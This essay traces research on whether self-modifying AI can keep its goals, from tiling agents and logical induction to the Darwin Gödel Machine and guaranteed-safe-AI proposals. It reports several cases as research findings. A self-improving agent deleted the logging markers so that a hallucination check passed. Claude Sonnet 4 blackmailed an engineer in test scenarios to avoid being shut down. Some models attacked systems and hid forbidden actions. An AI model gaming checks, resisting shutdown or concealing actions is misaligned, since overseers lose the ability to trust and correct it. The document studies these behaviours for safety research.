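This was far from an AI that anyone could build. The paper only defines the agent's expected utility in set theory, and nobody has to calculate it. A component called the *suggester* finds good actions and the proofs, but the paper does not specify how. The result therefore concerns the part of an AI that checks the suggester's output, though most of the intelligence would be in the suggester itself. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, though they thought it natural for reasoning about source code.

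### Probabilities in place of proofs

Christiano proposed that an agent should assign probabilities to statements it could neither prove nor disprove, including statements about its own probabilities. A formal system cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it might still be able to describe the probabilities it assigns to them.

Exact self-knowledge is impossible here too, because of sentences such as "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent assigns it 29%, the sentence is true and the agent can see that it is. If the agent assigns it 30%, the sentence is false.

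Christiano's solution was to let the agent know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. If P is the agent's probability function and φ is a statement, then:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent can assign the troublesome sentence a probability of 30% and be certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%. It remains unsure whether the probability is slightly below 30%, and gives that a 30% chance. The two numbers agree because the sentence is the claim that its own probability is below 30%.

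Christiano brought the idea to the November 2012 workshop. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz spent the week proving that one version after another would not work. They found a promising one the day after the workshop was due to end. They then used a standard fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent assignment of this kind exists.

The proof did not show how to calculate the probabilities. Yudkowsky also said nobody had yet worked out whether or how the result would let an AI approve its successor, so the original problem remained open.

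A commenter on the announcement found that Christiano's principle could allow bad decisions. In the commenter's example, an agent chooses between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $10 unless a particular self-referential sentence is true. The agent gives the sentence a 10% chance of being true, which makes the gamble seem worth $9. But its probabilities can obey the principle and still imply that the sentence would probably be true if the agent took the gamble. The agent then takes the $5, so it never gets any evidence against this strange belief.

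The procrastination paradox also recurred, in almost the same form as in proof-based systems. Christiano and his colleagues had shown that an agent can have coherent beliefs about its own beliefs, a substantial result in logic, but this did not establish that the agent could safely act on them.

### Chess with unlimited computing power

The purpose of the 2013 paper was to turn a vague worry into a problem precise enough to work on. Yudkowsky wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

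He compared the research to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. Knowing this isn't enough to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But he thought anyone who couldn't describe the unlimited player must be confused about chess and had no hope of designing a limited one. Likewise, he thought anyone who couldn't say how an AI with unlimited computing power would approve its successor was not ready to build a real AI that does so.

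He admitted that he could not be certain the comparison held. It supports the research as a test of understanding, but it doesn't show that an answer for the unlimited case will lead to a practical one. The paper itself stopped well short of practical AI. Its last chapters raised two problems that it did not solve even in part:

- **Probability:** In logic, a theorem remains a theorem however much else the agent learns. A probability can fall when new evidence arrives, so a successor that knows more may come to disagree with a judgement its builder relied on.
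- **Limited computing power:** An agent usually cannot find the best possible action. If it accepts any action that is good enough, that standard is too weak. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule, which compares switching with not switching, was not specified fully enough to fill the gap.

One commenter doubted the paper's choice of model, suggesting that there might be something like 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a future AI. Researchers could just as well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own rules of thumb. Research on any one model would then have only a tiny chance of being relevant, and it might be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like.

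Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one model to another. He would also count it as progress if somebody showed how an economy could build a second economy while keeping a fixed set of basic prices. Hutter's AIXI had helped because critics could say exactly what was wrong with it.

This is a good answer to the figure of 10¹⁰, which assumes that work on one model does not help with another. It is less persuasive about which problems to prioritise, because some ideas carry over much better than others, and nobody had shown that the main obstacle for agents that learn from data would be the same as for agents that act on proofs. Yudkowsky himself wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem would bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI.

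### The argument of October 2013

Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors, called a meeting at which MIRI discussed its strategy with informed sceptics of the programme. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who spoke for MIRI. Open Philanthropy published the discussion.

Yudkowsky said some parts of an AI needed less rigour than others. If one part searches for proofs and another checks them, it does not matter where the proofs come from, provided the searching part cannot break out and damage the rest. He wanted strict guarantees for the parts that control the AI's decisions and its changes to itself.

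Steinhardt thought the complexity of a general AI was a reason to favour statistical guarantees over formal ones. Yudkowsky accepted statistics where the conditions stay the same. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel. But a superintelligent AI would face choices its earlier versions had never had, so its past behaviour would be a sample from a different barrel. He did not believe testing alone could establish even a 90% chance of success.

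Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI without some robustness to change would stop working long before it became superintelligent. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous AIs might fail at ordinary tasks first, in which case safety and competence would be correlated to some extent. Yudkowsky agreed that safety requires competence, but saw no reason why a competent AI would have to be safe.

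His best argument concerned the difference between beliefs and values. If an AI comes to believe that objects fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the fault. But if an error changes 10% of its utility function, no prediction fails. In his words, "reality doesn't bite back", so the other 90% cannot detect the error.

This explains why competence might correct mistakes of fact without correcting damaged goals. It is also a reply to the hope, central to the 2001 design, that greater intelligence would make errors rarer. But it does not show that only a proof can protect the goals. For example, programmers could keep several copies of the utility function and compare them to detect accidental damage to one copy, though this would not help if the AI reinterpreted all the copies in the same wrong way.

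As Yudkowsky explained what the AI would prove, he weakened his proposal. He first suggested proving that the AI would update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. He then conceded that exact updating takes too much computation and suggested proving that the AI approximated it. He said this was probably impossible too, but that one might prove that each change could be *expected* to improve the AI's reasoning, without adding a new independent chance of error.

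Yudkowsky also estimated that 10% of the work would go into getting the AI's ultimate goal right, including the rules by which it would learn more specific goals. The other 90% would go into making the rest of the AI work so that this goal survived self-improvement. In May 2004, he had considered goal stability the easier problem in theory, but nine years of thinking about it had apparently made it look much larger.

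### Betting on mathematics

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) made reasoning about successors one of several research topics. Another was *logical uncertainty*, the uncertainty of a reasoner that has all the relevant facts but has not finished calculating. For example, a person who has not computed the trillionth digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7, although the digit is already fixed. An AI has the same kind of uncertainty about a successor whose code it can read but whose decisions it has not worked out.

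In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *logical induction*, a method for assigning such probabilities. It treats them as prices in a betting market. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the digit is even and another pays $1 if it is odd. If their prices add to $1.10, a trader can sell both tickets, pay out $1 and keep 10 cents whatever the digit is.

Traditional arguments for the laws of probability require that nobody can make a guaranteed profit in this way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that this is too strict for mathematics, because a trader who has already computed the digit can always beat one who hasn't. Logical induction requires only that the prices not be *easy* to exploit, taking into account how complicated a trader's strategy is and how much computation it needs.

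Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard, and that its beliefs then have many desirable properties, including some about its own beliefs. This went further than Christiano's result, which showed only that suitable probabilities exist. But the program is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so its early probabilities can be almost anything.

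That is a serious limitation for a self-modifying AI, because its early rewrites may determine the goals of all its later versions. Logical induction also did not provide a theory of how to act. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto tried to combine it with a decision theory suited to self-modification, but Demski and colleagues report that the result was not very good and did not lead to a theorem about tiling.

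MIRI changed its priorities twice in the years after it published logical induction. In December 2020, it announced that research it had begun in 2017 and kept mostly private had largely failed and would no longer be its main effort. This research was separate from the tiling papers, which the announcement did not assess. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought technical alignment work was very unlikely to succeed in time.

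### Successor approval without proof

Work on tiling continued on a small scale. Abram Demski's call for help with the project, *Seeking Collaborators*, identifies self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modifications. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport approached self-trust through expected utility, and so avoided Löb's theorem, which does not apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way.

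The researchers first needed a decision theory that an agent would have no reason to replace. In one thought experiment, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, agreeing to pay on heads has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse, since paying can only lose it money. If it foresees this before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

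*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes that motive. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. It therefore pays the $10 without rewriting itself first.

Demski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. They compared each such action with a similar one that leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will turn left tomorrow, or it might only pretend to use the iron and then choose to turn left anyway. If the results are the same, the robot gains nothing by rewiring itself. The agent does not need to know which way it will turn, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle.

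The assumptions are demanding. The environment must not reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses and must not trigger further modifications. The agent must know its own decision rule and must not underestimate the value of the choices it will make by that rule. In the paper's analogy, this is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

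Even with these assumptions, the conclusion is weaker than what Yudkowsky wanted in 2006. An agent that does not strictly prefer a modification may be indifferent to it, and so might still make it. The theorem also assumes that every modification has exactly its intended effect. It therefore supports the old argument that an agent will not want to change its goals, but it does not show what happens if the agent makes a mistake, which was Yudkowsky's question.

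Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), came closer to addressing that question by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski called this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, tries to relax the assumption about estimating future choices. It argues that an error in the agent's estimate can increase its preference for modifying itself by no more than the size of the error. As the agent learns, the average error falls towards zero. One version requires the agent to keep trying every ordinary option, though less and less often.

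An agent's average error can fall towards zero even if it never stops making serious errors. Suppose that it makes one at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on. After a million steps it has made seven, an average of 0.000007 per step. If any of these errors could permanently damage the agent's goals, a falling average would not be enough. Yudkowsky had asked for a limit on the total risk across all modifications, and this result does not provide one.

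Demski has since turned to trust between humans and AI. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he plans to use one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and then to ask when the first should trust the second.

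## Did the demand for proof survive deep learning?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2002. His demand for proof depended on an AI having readable code that people could state theorems about, and on its goals being written somewhere in that code. He also held that an AI that rewrote itself without a proof would probably lose its goals eventually. Deep learning systems meet neither condition, but how dangerous goal drift would be remains an open question.

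### A program made of numbers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of learned numbers W, adds a second learned list b, and applies a simple function f to each result:

h = f(Wx + b)

The list h then goes to the next layer. Training begins with random values and adjusts them, step by step, to reduce a score L for the network's errors on its training data. If θ stands for all the learned numbers, one step is:

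θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) gives how the error would change with each number, and η sets the size of the step. Programmers write these rules but not θ, which holds nearly everything the network has learned.

The guide *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* therefore describes language models as "grown, not built". Researchers who tried to read them first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats, but found that concepts were spread over combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 meant "chair" and 2 and 3 meant "bread". Even these combinations turned out to be vaguer than they first seemed, and different teams mapping the same network got different results.

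Suppose the letter-sorting machine now uses a network to determine where each item goes from a photograph of the conveyor belt. Engineers can prove that its chip multiplies correctly. If the network is small, they may also be able to prove that slightly brightening a particular photograph will not change the result. But they want to know that the machine will never shred a letter, and nobody can define "a letter" as a set of pixel values. The network may have learned something close to the concept, but it will have stored what it learned as unlabeled numbers.

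Yudkowsky made much the same objection in an online question-and-answer session in September 2021. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed making AI safe through mathematical proof, and pointed out that programmers could already prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic. Yudkowsky answered that rounding errors were never the danger. He could not see how to prove anything about a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that would imply it was not trying to harm people, and he asked Omohundro what such a theorem would state. Hibbard had told Yudkowsky in 2006 that a provable invariant seemed hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, and Yudkowsky had come to a similar view about the systems people were actually building.

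He also said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little design a network needed before it began to generalise, and by how quickly more computing power improved it. He could now imagine an AI passing human ability in interesting ways without any recursive self-improvement. This is another weakness in the old plan, because a proof of goal stability protects an AI's goals when it rewrites itself, but an AI that gets its abilities from training might be dangerous before its first rewrite.

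Researchers have since become better at reading networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal numbers in English and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. They scored the pair on how closely the reconstruction matched the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped its auditors find cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training does not require the descriptions to be true, and the researchers used other methods to check what they found. The descriptions can serve as evidence in an audit, but an engineer could not safely use them as axioms in a proof.

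A full account of a large network still seems distant. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how networks work. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that might help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading the models' output.

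In a modern AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, the only part engineers can still read is the ordinary software that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and records the results. They can prove things about that software, but most of the agent's intelligence is in the model.

### Goals without a goal system

The traffic controller of 2001 had "fewer accidents" stored as its supergoal. A network that learned to direct traffic from examples would have no stored supergoal. Its programmers would have written down the training score L, but L is part of the procedure that adjusts the network, and the finished network need not have it as a goal. Yudkowsky usually compares this to evolution, which selected humans for how well they passed on their genes but produced people who care about many other things.

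This is a bigger problem for the 2005 definition of Friendliness than unreadable code alone would be. The proof would have been about the AI's goal function and beliefs, so nobody could even state the theorem without first finding them.

AI companies do write down what they want, but in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should behave and why. The document affects a model only through training, and its effect depends on what else the training includes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents discussing a different set of principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. A programmer who inspected only the examples of good behaviour would therefore not know which values a model had learned.

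Training a network on a constitution is in one way closer to *Creating Friendly AI* than to the work of 2005. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its programmers' statements as evidence of what they meant rather than as commands with special authority. A constitution has no special authority over a network either. But the AI he proposed was supposed to know that it was interpreting someone's intentions, whereas a network might just learn to produce sentences like those in the constitution.

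Yudkowsky no longer says his side could produce a proof in time. In the 2021 discussion, he saw no technical plan that he expected to work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that developers grow AIs without understanding what they have grown and cannot reliably choose what those AIs will want. It calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky has kept the standard he set after 2002, that nobody should proceed without knowing that it is safe, but he now relies on governments to enforce it.

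### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programs that improve their own code now exist, and they work without proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but they tested each rewrite instead of requiring a proof that it would help. They argued that for most changes to an AI, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. For instance, a new tool for running tests might help a programming agent, or it might lead the underlying model to make mistakes.

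Their system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and a record of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

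The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to a weight w, which depends on its test score α and the number n of working offspring it already has:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The system is almost as likely to pick an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no working offspring (a weight of 0.047) as one that solves half and already has nine (0.050). This keeps the search from settling too early on the current leader. Two ancestors of the best agent the search produced had scored worse than their own parents.

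Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real bugs from published Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent when the starting agent made every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
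| Best agent when the system kept only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. This often happens after picking the best of many agents on a small test, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. Of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, 19 also appeared when the original agent did all the rewriting, so at most about 11 came from letting improved agents make later improvements. This is some evidence of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, but it is far from a hard takeoff. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

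The best agent's changes were ones a competent programmer might make. They let it view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage of text, and try a task several times and choose the best attempt. Some of the improvements carried over to other models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, and the starting agent scored 19.0%. A similar test on Polyglot produced gains of only about one percentage point, so the improvements do not always transfer.

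The system could not change the language models inside it or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and kept a record of each change. They reported no sign of malicious behaviour.

The researchers did find an agent that cheated. In a separate run, they tried to stop the underlying model from claiming that it had used a tool when it had not. The agent's code left a marker in the log each time it used a tool, and the test searched the model's text for imitations of these markers. One agent reached a perfect score after only two rounds of changes in its lineage because it had removed the markers, against instructions, leaving nothing for the test to find. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and saw more of this behaviour when they left it visible.

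The same problem had appeared earlier in Eurisko, when a rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Requiring proof would not necessarily have prevented the problem. If the designers had defined utility as the score on this test, a Gödel machine could have validly proved that removing the markers was an improvement.

Some other self-improving systems can change more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. It uses their results to estimate the value of later rewrites, which the Gödel machine had to prove in advance.

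### AI research by AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the software around a fixed network. AI companies get larger improvements by training new networks, and their existing models do a growing part of that work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic that says Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. That figure doesn't account for how important each task is, so it can't show how much Claude speeds up the research as a whole.

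Some of this research concerns the models' own values. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes an Anthropic system that looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, carried it out and kept what worked. It improved results on all ten benchmarks without reducing the models' general capabilities, though the improvements might not extend beyond those benchmarks. Still, an AI was choosing how to change the behaviour of other AIs, which is much closer to the subject of the 2006 chapter than a better file editor is.

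These agents are closer to the seed AI of 2001 than to the Gödel machine. They read code, form an idea of what is wrong with it, make a change and see whether it helps. They rely on fallible insight, as Yudkowsky expected, and can work on parts whose usefulness nobody could prove. In terms of his four levels, an agent that adds a way to view part of a file has connected a method to a simple measure of usefulness.

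But Yudkowsky's seed AI would have understood its own thinking because it could read the code that produced it. A language model can explain the Python program around its network but has no comparable access to the learned numbers in the network itself. When it helps train a successor, it works much as a human researcher does, by choosing data and methods and testing the result.

Modern self-improvement also uses more blind selection than Yudkowsky wanted. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines intelligent changes with an evolutionary archive, and it did much worse without the archive. The agent that removed its markers is a small example of the danger he saw in evolution, which preserves only what the tests reward.

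The companies do not propose to wait for a proof either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested an industry-wide speed limit to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. The limit would apply to a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December 2026 that this would not be enough. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability. Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including outside auditors, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. These measures would give people time and evidence but would not guarantee that the successor keeps its predecessor's values.

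### Do trained values last?

Yudkowsky had imagined goal drift in a single AI that passed its goals down a long chain of rewrites. In deep learning, a company trains each new network, often from scratch, and tries again to give it good values, so an error in one generation does not have to pass to the next. But if AIs choose the training data, design the tests and judge the results, a fault in their values could affect all three, and errors might then accumulate across generations.

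In 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he expected trained values to fail in a much more capable AI. He predicted that if developers trained a young AI to answer 5 to "2 + 2" in special contexts, then made it far more intelligent without retraining it, its general grasp of arithmetic would override the exception. He thought an AI's general ability to find plans that work might likewise override its training not to manipulate people.

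This reverses an argument he made in 2001, when he counted on a maturing AI to remove oddities such as a programmed belief that the sky is green. He now saw trained good behaviour as the oddity and expected intelligence to wear it away. Another participant answered that this would depend on how deep the training went, and that people would probably see warning signs before an AI became powerful.

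Experiments can provide some evidence of how deep training goes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, behaved in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar stories in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the stories also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

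The researchers then tried examples in which a user described an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. The AI itself faced no temptation and took no action. These examples worked as well as the stories that closely resembled the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

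These results give some support to the self-production argument of 2001. Yudkowsky had thought that a feature would last only if the AI had a reason for it, and Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching reasons worked better than teaching actions alone. They also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. This was a small test of whether values survive further change, because it covered only one more stage of training, under the company's control, and no model was trying to redesign itself.

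In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after it was trained on situations like those in the blackmail test. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which show that careful training can carry over, but it suggests that such success is hard to repeat across a whole character. Lindsey also mentioned models, trained and tested by their developers, that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

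Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub judged most current language models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Kaplan pointed out that Anthropic's larger recent models score better than its smaller ones on automated tests for misbehaviour. He added that the larger models are also more aware of being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that looked for this effect. Models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed in fact obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

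OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation. The largest test that the Darwin Gödel Machine used on SWE-bench had 200 tasks. If a change made an agent do serious harm in one task out of 10,000, a test of that size would have only about a 2% chance of including such a task. Yudkowsky's remark that "reality doesn't bite back" against damaged values also applies to these tests. Nearly half of the agents that the system produced on SWE-bench had lost the basic ability to edit code, and the system discarded them, but a loss of concern for people would not have lowered their scores.

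People still fear drift, although AI is no longer the kind for which Yudkowsky first described it. Nobody has shown that trained values inevitably drift, and there is now some evidence that they can last. But that evidence comes from short sequences of changes under human supervision, while the worst outcome he described would come from long, unsupervised sequences.

### Proving things about plans

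Omohundro argued in 2021 that even if nobody can prove that a network has good goals, it may still be possible to prove that what it does is safe. He would begin with limited systems rather than an unrestricted AI, and prove that each kept within its limits. His examples included a system that designs proteins and a robot butler that must stay on its owner's property. Special hardware would run an AI program only if it came with a valid proof.

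Omohundro expected AI systems soon to prove any theorem that a human mathematician could prove in a day. An early language model called GPT-f could already prove 56% of the 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. Checking proofs was already easy, since a program of about 500 lines could quickly verify the whole library.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues developed the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose many co-authors include Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability instead of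 a certainty:

P(specification holds | AI, world model) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the largest risk that the designers will accept.

In the post office example, a network might propose a plan for routing every letter. A small, readable program would check the plan against a map of the conveyor belts and reject it if any letter could reach the shredder. The network wouldn't need to be readable, because the theorem would be about the plan. Yudkowsky had suggested a similar way of separating searching from checking in 2013.

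This is the best answer so far to the problem of unreadable networks, but it moves much of the difficulty into the world model. If a worker moves a belt, the map is wrong and the proof no longer guarantees the letters' safety. A post office is at least small enough to map. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that for most serious AI threats, nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to support a strong guarantee. A participant in the 2021 discussion had similarly argued that existing proofs about numerical programs cover only how an algorithm runs, while its effects can spread far beyond the computer.

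Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models. A bridge designer does not simulate every atom in the steel, and a proof with a known margin for error may be much better than no proof. This reply works when people understand what could go wrong, but Yudkowsky was thinking of outputs such as the DNA sequences for new proteins, whose consequences a capable AI might understand but its human overseers would not. A specification for those outputs would need a model of a large part of biology.

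Yudkowsky also doubted that there would be time. Another participant had suggested using AI only for steps that people could check, but Yudkowsky expected a less careful group to build powerful AI decades before that method was ready. Legg had made much the same argument against Yudkowsky's own programme in 2008. The argument is no better a reason to give up on the research now than it was then, but it is a good reason not to depend on the research alone.

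Guaranteed safe AI also differs from what the Singularity Institute wanted, because it limits what an AI can do, whatever the AI's goals are. That risks the "Adversarial Swamp" of 2001, in which an AI's rules need protecting from the AI itself. A checker that approves conveyor-belt plans probably doesn't need such protection, but one that could stop a superhuman AI from achieving its goals might.

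### Seventeen million lines

Omohundro was right about how much work proof takes. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. Alpöge had written that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

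In 2005, Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would one day find proofs as well as a human mathematician. A system built on neural networks, an approach he had thought little of, has since done so.

The checking also worked much as he had described. Nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. The checkers ran several independent programs on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. According to Mint, two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Because of Löb's theorem, such a guarantee either relies on stronger assumptions or shows only that the program follows the rules.

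A valid proof of a different statement would have been worthless, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* explains. A program can run without errors even if someone has weakened the statement it was supposed to prove. The checkers used two independent comparison tools to guard against this. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. A further check found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

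That comparison was possible because mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone could prove it. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number s and returns another:

If ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Every term in that line has an exact definition. The theorem Yudkowsky wanted is just as short: the first AI is Friendly, and every Friendly version produces a Friendly successor.

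Nobody has defined "Friendly" in a way that a computer could use and people would accept. For a neural network, it is not even clear which features of its weights the definition should mention. A faster theorem prover would not solve this problem. Given the definition "keeps the reward channel at its maximum", it might quickly prove that an AI would satisfy this forever, and the result would be what Yudkowsky warned about in 2005.

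An AI could suggest a definition, but people would have to check it. Although a small program can reject a false step in a proof no matter who wrote it, only people can judge whether a definition captures what they care about. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that a superhuman AI could mislead people who tried to assess its arguments, so they would need some reason to trust the AI beforehand.

If proofs were easy to produce, they could still help people catch bad definitions. For example, people could use a prover to check whether an AI might satisfy the definition about the reward channel by increasing an internal counter while nobody pressed the button. If somebody thought to check this, a proof that it could would expose the mistake before anyone built the AI.

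Proof could also be useful for the readable code around a network. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, designers could require a proof that every new version of an agent still leaves a marker in the log whenever it uses a tool. They could state that property exactly, and the agent that removed its markers would have failed to meet it. But the agent might then have found another way to cheat, which the designers would also have had to describe.
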